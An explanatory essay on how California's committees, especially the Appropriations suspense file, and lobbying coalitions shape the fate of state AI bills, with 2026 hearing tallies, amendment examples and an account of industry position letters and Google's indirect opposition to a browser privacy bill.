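# How Appropriations Committees and Industry Coalitions Decide the Fate of State AI Bills

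## How a state AI bill becomes law, and where it can stop

A state AI bill is a proposal in a US state legislature to regulate how companies or public bodies build, sell or use artificial intelligence. California's bills get the most attention, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. The California Legislature passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on the last day of its 2026 session alone.

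Few failed bills are defeated in open debate. Usually a committee declines to hear them or holds them on grounds of cost. Other bills advance only after losing their strongest requirement, so the full chamber never votes on the original version. Lobbying, cost, flaws in the bills, or the governor's veto may explain which safety rules become law. Weighing these explanations requires knowing who can stop a bill and when, and California has more stopping points than a newcomer would guess.

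### The kinds of AI bill

Most of the bills concern frontier models, automated decisions, chatbots or training data. Frontier model bills apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the bills usually define by training compute, cost or the developer's revenue. They typically require developers to publish a safety plan and report dangerous incidents. Training data bills would make developers disclose what text, images or other material they used to build a model.

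Automated decision bills concern software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing decisions. A recent example is SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act," which restricts how employers use such software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. ("SB" marks a bill that began in the Senate, and "AB" marks one that began in the Assembly.)

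Chatbot bills mostly aim to protect children. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. It also lets an injured child sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's survey of the year's notable bills, no other bill created a new right to sue. The rest leave enforcement to state agencies and the attorney general.

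### From introduction to signature

Only a legislator or a legislative committee can introduce a bill. In California, the legislator who carries the bill is its author, and the outside group that backs it, and has often drafted it, is its sponsor. (In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator, which causes confusion.) Senator Jerry McNerney was the author of SB 947, and the California Federation of Labor Unions was its sponsor. The California Chamber of Commerce, known as CalChamber, led the opposition. The bill itself does not name its sponsor because the California Legislature's *Joint Rules* (2025) forbid any statement in a bill that somebody requested it. The sponsor's name appears in committee staff's reports instead.

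Bills with sponsors succeed more often than bills without them. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law*, a public broadcaster's count for the 2013–14 session, put the success rate at 67 percent for bills with a listed sponsor and 43 percent for all bills. The figures are old, and they do not measure how much a sponsor helps, because a group with paid lobbyists presumably prefers bills that can win.

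A new bill goes first to the Rules Committee of its chamber, where the leadership chooses the policy committees that will hear it. In 2026 the leaders were Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and Senate President pro Tempore Monique Limón, both Democrats. They can send a bill to two policy committees instead of one, and both must approve it.

Policy committees judge a bill on its merits, and their chairs have far more power than a single vote. The California State Assembly's *2025 - 2026 Committee Rules* for its privacy committee, which heard SB 947, let the committee decide when to hear a bill. The chair may refuse to schedule a bill if its author has not supplied the paperwork, and may limit the witnesses and the time. KQED reported that when the Assembly voted on new rules strengthening chairs' control over hearings, Republican Assemblyman Jay Obernolte objected that a chair could now "essentially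 kill a bill by denying it a hearing". A bill that gets a hearing needs votes from a majority of all the committee's members to pass, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

Before the hearing, committee staff write a bill analysis that explains what the bill would change and usually lists the organisations for and against it. Staff compile the list from position letters, in which organisations tell the committee that they support the bill, oppose it, or would support it if the author made certain amendments. The privacy committee's staff must mention letters that arrive by noon on the Tuesday of the week before the hearing, but may leave out later ones. They have until 24 hours before the hearing to publish the analysis.

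Much of what outsiders know about who fought over an AI bill comes from these lists, which committees compile differently. The Senate Human Services Committee leaves out letters marked "oppose unless amended". On an older page, the California State Senate's *Position Letters*, a committee said it would list such letters as opposition. Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee list no supporters or opponents in their fiscal analyses. An organisation can therefore appear as an opponent in one analysis and be missing from the next without having changed its position.

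The letters are public records, but the Legislature does not post them online. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, tried to get direct access and reported that people have to request the letters from staff bill by bill. Jerry Hill, a former Democratic senator, told CalMatters that some committee staff slanted their analyses, which is a reason to read the letters as well as the summaries.

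After the policy committees, any bill that would appropriate money or cause substantial state spending goes to the Appropriations committee under the Joint Rules. The committee reviews what the bill would cost the state. AI bills often qualify because an agency has to receive reports or enforce the duties the bill creates. Bills above a cost threshold go on the suspense file, a holding list that the committee decides all at once shortly before a deadline. In 2026, Buffy Wicks chaired the Assembly's committee and Sabrina Cervantes chaired the Senate's. Chairs typically give no public reason for holding one bill and releasing another, according to *How California Policies Are Made*, a guide by the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group.

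On the floor, most bills need a majority of all members, which is 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate. A bill meant to take effect immediately needs two thirds. A bill that passes moves to the second chamber, where it again goes through a policy committee, the Appropriations Committee and a floor vote.

If the second chamber amends the bill, the first must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. Concurrence is usually a formality, but if the amendments change the substance of the bill, the Joint Rules allow the first chamber's leaders to refer it to a committee again, and that committee can hold it. If the first chamber refuses to concur, a conference committee of three members from each chamber tries to agree on a text.

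The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this hardly ever happens, so the governor's decision is almost always final. Newsom's decision may depend on things other than the bill's content. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders told him their support for any presidential run would depend on nine AI bills. Seven succeeded, and Newsom vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. The year before, he had vetoed several AI bills that unions wanted. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but it doesn't prove that Newsom would otherwise have vetoed the seven.

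### The two-year session and the 2026 calendar

California's Legislature works in two-year sessions that begin after each general election. A bill that stalls in the first year can carry over into the second as a "two-year bill." AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a system of outside AI auditors, were both introduced in 2025 and became law in 2026. A bill held in committee in 2025 was stopped for the year, but a bill held in August 2026 was dead, and its author would have to start again with a new number in the session that convenes on December 7.

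Two-year bills are hard to trace. The California Globe has pointed out that the Legislature's website has no entry that marks a bill as a two-year bill. If a committee never heard a bill, its history may end with the referral.

The California Legislature's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026) lists the main dates of the second year, and Szigeti's *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action* (2026) gives those of the suspense hearings.

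| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 31 | Last day for each chamber to pass its own bills left over from 2025 |
| February 20 | Last day to introduce new bills |
| May 15 | Last day for Appropriations committees to release bills from their own chamber |
| May 29 | Last day for each chamber to pass its own bills |
| July 2 | Last day for policy committees to release bills |
| August 13 | Final suspense hearings, one day before the Appropriations deadline |
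| August 21 | Last day to amend bills on the floor |
| August 31 | Last day for each chamber to pass bills |
| September 30 | Last day for the governor to sign or veto |
| November 30 | Session formally ends |

The January deadline applied only to bills still in the chamber where they began. A 2025 bill that had crossed over could wait until the summer. In odd-numbered years, legislative leaders choose an end date in September, and the governor's deadline falls in October. In even-numbered years, the state constitution sets the end date at August 31, with a few exceptions, such as bills that take effect immediately.

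In 2026, there were eighteen days between the suspense hearings and the end of the session. Many of the bills still needed two floor votes in that time, one in the second chamber and one on concurrence. A bill must also be online in its final form for 72 hours before the last vote. An author who learned on August 13 that the committee had rewritten a bill had little time to negotiate to reverse any of the changes.

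### How a bill dies without a vote against it

CalMatters (2024) found that only 25 of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session failed because a majority voted no.

| How the bill died, 2023–24 | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On the suspense file | 1,045 | 43% |
| Chair never scheduled a hearing | 668 | 28% |
| Author withdrew it | 364 | 15% |
| Had a hearing, then went no further | 274 | 11% |
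| Too few members voted | 27 | 1% |
| Majority voted no | 25 | 1% |

The count covers bills on every subject, so it gives only a baseline for AI bills. Withdrawn bills are also hard to separate from the others, since authors sometimes withdraw a bill because they have learned privately that it will not pass. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic assemblyman, told CalMatters that some speakers made authors prove they had the votes before a bill could come up at all.

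Even a roll call can kill a bill without leaving much of a record, because not voting has the same effect as voting "no". CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting* found that at least 22 bills failed in 2025 because so many members did not vote. Democrats, who control both chambers, voted "no" less than 1 percent of the time. Former legislators and other insiders said members avoid "no" votes because they can offend the colleague who wrote the bill and anger wealthy lobbying organisations. The website shows NVR, for "no vote recorded", whether a member was ill or standing in the corridor.

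Two 2026 bills, AB 2063 by Republican Greg Wallis and AB 2557 by Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required the Legislature to post the position letters online. Neither received a hearing in the Assembly, so no member had to vote against publishing the letters. CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for Blanca Pacheco, chair of the Assembly Rules Committee, saying that Pacheco supported better public access but wanted to achieve it "without requiring legislation".

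Political scientists call this practice negative agenda control, and California is far from the only state that uses it. It can fairly be defended as a way to save time. Members introduce nearly 5,000 bills in a session, some only to make a point, and a full debate on each would leave little time for those with a chance of passing. Colorado's voters nonetheless chose in 1988 to require a public hearing for every bill. The defence is weaker when a bill has passed one chamber and the second chamber's policy committees before it is blocked, because it has already shown that it has support. The public seldom learns what changed.

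### How a bill passes without its main duty

A bill keeps its number, and usually its author and title, however much legislators amend it. In the most extreme case, which the California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* calls a hijack, amendments delete the whole text and insert provisions on another subject, with or without the author's permission. Amendments to AI bills more often narrow the bill's coverage, requirements or enforcement.

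SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, required employers to give notice when AI or other automation led them to stop hiring for a job permanently. Szigeti notes that by August 2026, amendments had limited this requirement to establishments with 75 or more workers.

Some amendments go further and remove a bill's main requirement. For example, a bill might begin by requiring an outside audit of every frontier model and end by requiring each developer to publish its own safety policy. If the governor signs it, it will count as a success in a tally of AI bills, and its author may announce it as one. Readers can see what was lost only by comparing successive versions of the bill. A low count of dead bills would therefore be a poor measure of how safety rules fare.

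Authors make many of these amendments themselves, to win a chair's support or to persuade an opponent to drop its objection. But to reduce a bill's cost, the Appropriations committees may also amend it significantly without the author's consent, according to the account of the August 2026 suspense hearings in *Legislative Update* (2026), published by CSAC, the association that lobbies for California's counties. The author can then take the amended bill to the floor or abandon it.

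## The suspense file: how California's appropriations committees hold and amend bills

On August 13, 2026, California's two Appropriations committees ruled on 854 measures. They held 229, which killed them for the session, and sent another 284 to the floor with amendments. Almost all the measures had already passed one chamber. The two hearings ran at the same time, and neither committee took testimony.

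The practice goes back to the 1980s and exists because a committee that takes up bills one at a time can find each affordable and still approve more than the state can pay for. Setting the costly ones aside and deciding them together lets members compare them with each other and with the budget. A bill above the threshold in both chambers goes through this process twice, first in its own chamber and then in the other. By August the Legislature has already passed the year's budget, so much of what the committees release then will need money the budget doesn't include.

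### Who estimates the cost

When a bill arrives from a policy committee, the Appropriations staff write a fiscal estimate, taking most of their figures from the agencies that would carry out the bill. A department estimates how many people it would need to write regulations or read reports, and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, estimates the cost of extra cases. The governor's budget office, the Department of Finance, may also give its view. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* require the chair to let the Department of Finance testify before a bill goes on the suspense file.

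It makes sense to ask the agencies for estimates because they know their own work best, but they are hardly neutral. A department that does not want a new job has a reason to estimate high, and so does one that wants more staff. Most departments also answer to the governor, who may dislike the bill and will decide whether to sign or veto it if it passes. Neither committee's rules require anyone outside government to check the figures.

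The Senate's rules define cost broadly. A "fiscal impact" includes lost revenue and "cost pressures", a Capitol term for spending that a bill does not require but makes harder to avoid. For example, if a bill lets people sue, the courts may get more cases without more funding. The Senate committee also disregards any income that would offset the cost, so a regulatory programme fully funded by fees on companies still counts at its full cost. A pilot project counts at what it would cost to run statewide, so legislators cannot use a small pilot to stay under the threshold.

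### Which bills go on the file

In the Senate, a bill goes on the suspense file if it would cost $50,000 or more in any year from private funds or from the General Fund, the state's main account. The threshold is $150,000 for special funds, which hold fees and taxes reserved for particular purposes. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *2025-26 Committee Rules* set the threshold at $150,000 for every kind of fund and apply it to revenue gains as well as losses. A bill that would cost the General Fund $100,000 a year therefore goes on the Senate's file but not necessarily on the Assembly's.

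Summaries by outside groups tend to simplify the thresholds. CSBA's *Legislature’s Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings* (2026), written for the state's school boards, lists the Senate threshold as $50,000 and omits the higher one for special funds.

These thresholds are low. With benefits included, $50,000 would not pay for one full-time state analyst for a year. A bill that requires an agency to receive and act on companies' incident reports will probably qualify. The file therefore includes many bills that simply give a state body some work, though it is often described as the place for expensive bills.

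The Assembly committee also generally puts bills on the file, whatever their cost, if their main purpose is to create a task force, commission, pilot project, report or study. A bill whose author has replaced a binding rule with a study may therefore still go on the file. Both committees exempt a few bills carried by the chairs of the budget and Appropriations committees, such as those that pay legal settlements.

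Bills that cost the state little can skip this process. Under Senate Rule 28.8, the chair alone may decide that a bill has no significant fiscal impact and send it straight to the Senate floor without a hearing or substantive amendments. The Assembly's nearest equivalent is a consent calendar, which the chair prepares with the vice chair's agreement. It is stricter because a bill must also be uncontroversial and have drawn no dissenting votes in the Assembly. Any committee member can remove a bill from the calendar.

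### Placing 415 bills on the file in one day

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 3, 2026* (2026) covers 563 measures, all from the Assembly. The committee placed 415 of them on the suspense file, each by a vote of 7 to 0. The chair sent 113 directly to the floor under Rule 28.8. The committee postponed 28, and bill authors cancelled the hearings on four more. The remaining three bills got an ordinary decision that day. One of them, AB 2050, on the reserve accounts of homeowners' associations, passed 4 to 1.

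Discussing each of the 415 for two minutes would have taken nearly fourteen hours, and the results were ready by 8:22 that evening. Yet this is the hearing meant for testimony. Both committees tell authors to present their testimony at a bill's first hearing, even if the bill is obviously headed for the suspense file, because they take no testimony when they decide the bill. Speakers must address the cost, and in the Senate they may discuss policy only if the chair or another member raises it. If an author waives the presentation by letter, the committee hears only from members of the public and others who attend.

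Unanimous votes to place bills on the suspense file don't show whether members support them. The Assembly's rules describe the move as "without prejudice", and members can vote for it whether they support or oppose the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7 to 0 on August 3 to place AB 412, on copyrighted material in AI training data, on its suspense file, and held the bill ten days later.

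The bargaining happens between the two hearings, and the committees' rules encourage some of it. The Assembly Appropriations Committee "strongly recommends" that authors show draft amendments to its staff before the deadline, and the Senate committee sets special deadlines for authors who want to amend bills on the file. Lobbying groups also use this time. CSAC, the counties' association, sent letters to both committees before the August hearings and spoke with their members and staff. These conversations are private, and neither committee's rules require a record of who asked for which change.

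An author has little leverage once a bill is on the suspense file. In the Senate, the bill can reach the floor only if the committee or the full Senate acts. The chair chooses when to bring it back before the committee, with two days' notice. If the committee takes a bill off the file only to amend it, the bill goes back on the file afterwards. In principle, a majority of senators could remove a bill from the file over the committee's objection, but they would have to defy their own leadership.

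### Counting the results of August 13

At the final hearing, the bills appear on the Assembly committee's agenda as "From Suspense File – For Vote Only", and their authors do not have to attend. The committee's published results, arranged alphabetically by author, look very much like the script for the hearing. The outcomes column is headed "Reco", presumably short for "recommendation", and several entries are in the first person. The entry for SB 1149, on bereavement leave, reads: "Do pass. And I’d like to add on as a principal co-author." Evidently somebody wrote that line for the chair to read aloud. The decision was made earlier, out of public view, and the hearing announced it.

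The official lists are the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) and the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026). Counting their entries gives these totals:

| Outcome on August 13, 2026 | Senate committee | Assembly committee | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released unchanged | 247 (44%) | 94 (32%) | 341 (40%) |
| Released with amendments | 165 (29%) | 119 (41%) | 284 (33%) |
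| Held | 149 (27%) | 80 (27%) | 229 (27%) |
| Total | 561 | 293 | 854 |

Other published totals range from about 700 to 859. CSAC gives 854 and puts the share held at about a quarter, which matches the lists. CSBA counts 566 in the Senate and 293 in the Assembly, for a total of 859. The extra five appear on the Senate's full record for the day, but the committee did not decide them from the file. It postponed three, and two went to the floor under Rule 28.8. RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), which the rural counties' association published on the day of the hearings, gives the lowest figure. That figure is too low and comes with no breakdown.

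By this count, a bill was more likely to leave the suspense file with amendments than to be held there, and in the Assembly committee amendment was the most common outcome. News coverage of these hearings, however, usually leads with the bills that died.

The two committees held almost exactly the same share of their bills, although they have different chairs and different thresholds. Such a close match would be more likely if both were working towards a rough quota than if they judged each bill only on its cost, but one day's results can't establish that they were.

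### What the public can see

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results Aug 13, 2026* (2026) lists a vote for each bill the committee released, such as 7–0 or 5–2. The committee reopened nine favourable votes, and each time the bill ended with more support than before. AB 713, on jobs for college students, went from 5–2 to 7–0. The 149 bills the committee held are marked only "Held in Committee and under submission", with no votes listed, so no senator is on record as having opposed any of them.

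Neither committee's list includes reasons for holding bills, the estimated costs of individual bills, or the combined cost of the released bills.

The Assembly committee's list describes each amendment in a phrase, but the Senate committee's list marks 165 bills only "Do Pass as Amended". To learn what changed in those bills, readers have to wait for the new text or hear from somebody who was involved.

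AB 690 shows how much a bill can change when a committee releases it "as amended". The bill concerned lawyers for criminal defendants who can't afford one. Many counties pay private lawyers for this work, sometimes with a flat fee regardless of how long the case takes. On the day of the hearing, RCRC described the bill as a blanket ban on flat fees and per-case payment that would also make counties follow new workload standards drafted by the State Public Defender. The Senate committee released the amended bill by 5 to 2. A week later, CSAC explained that the ban on flat fees now covered only cases in which the defendant faced death or life without parole, and that counties had to consider the workload standards rather than comply with them.

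AB 690 therefore survived the hearing, but most of the defendants it was written for lost the protection against flat fees. The counties, which had opposed the bill because of its costs, still opposed the smaller version. The amendments may well have saved public money, since better-paid defence lawyers cost more. But in amending the bill, the committee also made a policy decision about whether a person accused of burglary should have a lawyer who earns nothing extra for working longer on the case. The Senate list does not show that decision.

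The Assembly's phrases are more useful but short, and more than a dozen contain some version of "among other changes". Some of the amendments they describe would plainly save money. The committee cut a bond for scientific research to $5 billion (SB 895), made Medi-Cal coverage of acupuncture depend on a future appropriation (SB 944), and removed a section of an electricity bill to reduce the Public Utilities Commission's workload (SB 905).

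Other amendments are harder to explain as budgeting. The committee removed the antitrust provisions from a bill on price gouging (SB 1365). It restored the existing standard for detaining juveniles in a bill that would have changed it (SB 1009). It also amended a bill on living alongside wildlife to allow dogs to pursue wolves in certain circumstances (SB 1135). The first two changes could have fiscal reasons, since antitrust cases need government lawyers and juvenile detention costs money, but it is difficult to find a fiscal reason for the wolf provision.

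In a few cases the committee replaced a bill's main provision with a study. SB 328 concerned the fees that businesses pay for generating and handling hazardous waste. The committee replaced its contents with a requirement that the state's toxics department report on how the fees affect affordable housing projects. The list also includes a first-person request to join the bill as a principal co-author, so the bill's author may not have minded the change.

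### The case for the process, and the case against

The best argument from defenders of the suspense file is that somebody has to add up the costs of bills, and policy committees are badly placed to do it. A health committee compares health bills with each other and never has to choose between a health programme and a wildfire programme. Even if each of the 854 measures cost only $150,000 a year, which would not look extravagant for a single bill, together they would cost about $128 million a year, and many cost far more than $150,000.

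Some holds also have innocent explanations. Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel had two bills titled "Housing programs: financing", and the Senate committee released one and held the other. According to RCRC, AB 1576, on a workers' compensation fund, competed with a proposal already moving through the budget process. Of four linked bills that CSBA sponsored on gaps in pupils' achievement, the committee released the one that called for a state plan and held the three that would have added a public tracking tool, an evaluation by the Legislative Analyst's Office and an advisory commission. The committee seems to have been trying to fund the plan and save money on the extras.

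CSAC reports that many people also see the file as a way to shorten the list of bills each chamber must get through before the session ends. That goal is reasonable with eighteen days left, but it gives the committee a reason to hold bills that the state could easily afford.

Critics object more to a fiscal committee's failure to explain its decisions than to the committee's existence. If a committee said it was holding a bill because of its cost, the author could make the bill cheaper. If the real reason is an opponent's objection or a leader's dislike and the committee doesn't disclose it, the author can't respond and voters can't hold anyone responsible. The rules make this worse by limiting witnesses to the subject of cost, even though the committee may then rewrite the bill's policy.

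This criticism seems to me to have the better of the argument on disclosure, whatever one thinks of the rest.

 Weighing costs doesn't require secrecy. The Assembly committee publishes a description of every amendment, and its budget work has not visibly suffered for it.

In a regulatory bill, cost and policy are often hard to separate, because a state agency spends money on a safety rule mainly by enforcing it. An amendment that removes inspectors, reporting or lawsuits will lower the fiscal estimate, but it will also leave companies freer to ignore the rule. Even a committee that wanted only to save money would therefore tend to weaken enforcement.

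### Telling fiscal reasons from political ones

Cost does not explain some of the results of August 13, when an expensive bill advanced and a cheaper one was held. AB 1383 would let police officers and firefighters retire earlier on public pensions. RCRC, which opposed it, estimated that it would increase the value of future benefits by $4.8 billion in the state's largest pension system alone. The Senate committee released it unchanged on a 7–0 vote. The same day, the Assembly committee held SB 1382, which would have required the transportation department to tell local officials by April 1 each year when it planned to reopen mountain roads.

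A defender could reply that a budget committee should consider a bill's value as well as its cost. But that requires a fairly large policy judgement, such as deciding that earlier retirement for firefighters is worth billions and a letter about mountain roads is worth nothing.

The author's party offers a broader test. Matching the lists of the Senate Appropriations Committee and the Assembly Appropriations Committee with the authors' parties gives a striking difference:

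| Author | Measures | Held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 101 | 52 | 51% |
| Democrat or a committee | 753 | 177 | 24% |

Democrats control both committees, which held Republican measures at more than twice the rate of other measures. Nearly all of the Republican measures had already passed a chamber with a large Democratic majority, so most were not partisan provocations. Cost may explain some of the difference, since Republicans often propose tax relief, which can be expensive. But the Assembly committee released a property tax exemption for veterans by Bob Archuleta, a Democrat, after limiting it to the first $1 million of a home's value, while the Senate committee held one for disabled veterans by Jeff Gonzalez, a Republican. The second bill may have been redundant. The overall gap is hard to attribute to cost alone, but it is of limited help in understanding what happens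 to AI bills, since Democrats write most of them.

A proper study would compare all the bills on the file by estimated cost and test whether, among bills of similar cost, those with powerful opponents died more often. But a department might exaggerate a bill's cost because the governor dislikes the bill, and the study would then count a political objection as a fiscal one. Researchers could check for this by comparing past estimates with what agencies spent when similar bills became law.

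Amendments may reveal a committee's motives more clearly than holds do. Staff could estimate a bill's cost before and after the committee amended it. If the committee removed the bill's main duty and the estimated cost hardly changed, saving money was probably not the reason.

Bills that return year after year also help show whether the committees are holding a bill for lack of money. RCRC notes that AB 1564, on confidential conversations between public employees and their unions, had failed six times before the Senate committee held it in 2026. California's budget has swung between large surpluses and large deficits in recent years, so if the committees hold a bill in both kinds of year, lack of money is probably not the reason.

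Because the two chambers use different thresholds, a bill that would cost the General Fund between $50,000 and $150,000 goes on the suspense file in the Senate but can avoid it in the Assembly. Comparing how such bills fare in each chamber would be close to a natural experiment. It would show how much the file itself reduces a bill's chances, though not why members held a bill.

The most direct reform would be a recorded vote on every bill. Colorado's 1988 constitutional amendment comes close, because it gives committees the opportunity to hear and vote on each bill. In California, such a vote would put Appropriations members on record about the bills they hold as well as those they release. Smaller changes would need no constitutional amendment. The Senate committee could describe its amendments as the Assembly committee does, and both could print the estimated cost beside each result. The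 2026 bills on publishing position letters would not have required either committee to explain why it held a bill.

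## Who lobbies on state AI bills, and how coalition letters are used

The Appropriations committees seldom explain why they hold or amend a bill, so outsiders have to use lobbying reports, position letters and publications from the organisations involved to work out who wanted that outcome. Many of the same organisations lobby on one AI bill after another, though not always on the same side.

### The business groups

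CalChamber usually leads the opposition in California. It represents businesses of every kind, including companies that use AI and companies that sell it. Each year it labels some bills "cost drivers" because it expects them to raise costs for businesses and consumers. CalChamber's *Affordability Agenda Recap Following Key Fiscal Hurdle* (2026) counts 31 of these in 2026, of which only six were still alive and on the suspense file in August. Three of the six concerned AI: SB 947 on automated decisions at work, SB 951 on layoffs, and AB 2575 on AI tools in health care. All three got through the hearing. The committees held only one of the six, a bill on permits for industrial projects.

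CalChamber credits "months of advocacy" for how few bills survived. It has an interest in saying so, and most bills that die have other weaknesses too. But judging by the count, its opposition seems to have done more damage before August than at the final hearing, at least that year.

The technology industry also has its own trade associations. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represent companies large and small. Chamber of Progress makes similar arguments in language aimed at Democrats, and NetChoice also challenges state internet laws in court. Google has belonged to or funded all four. A large company can therefore belong to or fund several groups on a list of opponents without being listed itself.

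Startups have a separate lobby, the American Innovators Network, which began in April 2025. It named the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among its founding partners, along with three young technology companies. The network says it represents "Little Tech" against the handful of giants that dominate policy debates. Axios (2025) reported that it would work on both state and federal policy. Within months, it was sending New York legislators a memo against the RAISE Act, the state's frontier model bill, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that after the bill passed, the network's two venture capital backers supported a campaign for a veto.

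### Unions, safety groups and other participants

Unions are the strongest organised supporters of AI bills in Sacramento, especially bills about work. Children's groups such as Common Sense Media focus on chatbots, while consumer groups focus on privacy and automated decisions. Encode, a youth-led organisation, works on frontier model safety. Public bodies can also sponsor bills. The California Privacy Protection Agency, for example, sponsored a 2025 bill on web browsers.

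Apart from the unions, these groups have had little money. TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy in 2025, less than a twentieth of what Meta spent on lobbying in California. Encode's political committee had about $120,000 when Jenkins (2025) wrote *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*.

PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, a summary of a Politico report from September 2026, says that safety groups can now afford a permanent presence in state capitals, some with support connected to Anthropic. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its competitors. The company replies that its proposals cover only developers earning more than $500 million a year, which would include Anthropic and exempt startups. The proposals could be good policy and also benefit Anthropic.

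Anthropic is not always on the side of regulation. *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) lists it with Amazon and the utility PG&E, which spent the most, among the companies spending money in Sacramento as the Legislature considered seven bills to regulate data centres.

Some opponents have no stake in selling AI. Hospitals object to rules on the software they use, and courts may object to bills that would bring them more cases. Civil-liberties groups sometimes oppose child safety or copyright bills because they expect the bills to lead to age checks or limits on speech. Their objections can carry weight with Democrats who would discount the same argument from Meta.

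### How a joint letter is made

One organisation drafts a coalition letter, sends it to likely allies and adds the logo of each one that agrees to sign. Lobbyists call this a "NASCAR letter", after the sponsors' logos on racing cars.

On July 31, 2026, CalChamber sent a coalition letter to Sabrina Cervantes, chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee. The letter, *AB 1776 (Aguiar-Curry) COMPETE Act* (2026), opposed an antitrust bill that the committee was due to hear three days later. The logos at the top included those of hospitals, grocers, estate agents, dairy producers, farmers and kidney clinics, and CCIA posted the letter on its website. The letter was labeled "COST DRIVER", which refers to costs for businesses and consumers, whereas the committee's job is to review costs to the state.

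Legislators can learn from a letter like this that a bill worries more than one industry. They learn much less about how worried each signer is, because adding a logo takes almost no effort. Bianca Blomquist of Small Business Majority, a nonprofit, told reporters that small business owners and their partner organisations often sign on "without having an understanding" of what a bill does. The next section takes up the statistical question of whether a longer list of opponents lowers a bill's chances.

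Committees have different rules for coalition letters. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) requires the name of each organisation and of a person responsible for its position, but no signature. The Senate Human Services Committee wants a logo and a signature from each organisation, and may still note the coalition's submission as a single letter. The same forty groups could therefore be listed individually in one committee's analysis but appear as a single entry in another's.

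### "Oppose" and "oppose unless amended"

An organisation that writes "oppose" wants the bill to fail in its current form. An organisation that writes "oppose unless amended" names the changes that would end its opposition. CalChamber took an "oppose unless amended" position in 2026 on SB 900, which would require campaign mailings to list a committee's top five contributors.

The Senate privacy committee lists "oppose unless amended" as opposition but leaves out "support if amended". If five groups would support an AI bill once it was amended and another five would only stop opposing it, the committee's analysis will show five opponents and no supporters. The rule makes bills under negotiation look less popular than they are. The California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition* gives the rules of another committee, which lists no conditional positions at all. This avoids the problem,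 but readers of that committee's analyses can't see which groups are bargaining.

Lists also go out of date. The privacy committee assumes that an organisation's old position stands unless it receives a new letter, so its list can include an objection that the bill's author has already addressed. The Human Services Committee requires a new letter whenever a bill changes substantially, so an unresolved objection can drop off its list if the organisation doesn't write again.

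### How an amendment buys neutrality

An organisation that gets the changes it asked for often moves to "neutral", meaning it stops lobbying against the bill but doesn't endorse it. Bill authors value this because each opponent that drops out gives wavering members one less reason to abstain. CalChamber also gains leverage by publishing every autumn how each legislator voted on the bills it considers important.

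Winning a lobbying group's neutrality can require giving up most of a bill. SB 1168, by Jerry McNerney, began as a surcharge on the energy that data centres use. After amendments on June 15, 2026, it only required the Public Utilities Commission to assess ways of making data centres pay a reasonable share of the costs of serving them. CalChamber (2026) recorded the change in its July status report on the year's bills and moved to neutral.

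AB 1979, by Mia Bonta, regulated AI tools in health facilities. CalChamber objected to its oversight requirements and its rules on liability for harm. After amendments relaxed the oversight requirements and replaced the liability rules, CalChamber reclassified the bill as a "Former Cost Driver". CalChamber said the original bill would also have stopped unlicensed people from using AI tools. If so, it could have caused real problems in hospitals. An amendment that satisfies an opponent may also correct a mistake, but the opponent's own summary is not a reliable way to tell whether it did.

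Amending a bill to address opponents' objections does not guarantee that they will become neutral. Before the Senate Appropriations Committee released AB 1776 in August, legislators removed the provision that would have let private parties sue, but CalChamber remained opposed. It also continued to oppose AB 2575, the other health care AI bill, after that bill was amended. A careful bill's author would get a promise of neutrality before agreeing to an amendment, but that isn't possible when the committee imposes the change.

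### Google and the browser privacy bill

Position letters are useful evidence only if their signatories are the organisations behind the campaign. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* documents a case in which the company with the most at stake kept its name off the opposition.

AB 566, a 2025 bill by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, required web browsers to let people automatically tell every website not to share their personal data. Google makes the most widely used browser and earns much of its income from advertising that relies on such data. It took no public position on the bill, but in April it emailed small business owners on its mailing list, including one who lived in Rhode Island. The email warned that the bill would hurt their ability to reach customers through online ads and asked them to sign a petition.

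The petition came from the Connected Commerce Council, a lobbying group that says it represents small businesses and lists Google and Amazon as funders. In 2022 the council published a directory of 5,000 members, then took it down. Many of the businesses in it told Politico they were not members. Google had used the same kind of email campaign in 2024 against a similar bill, which Newsom vetoed.

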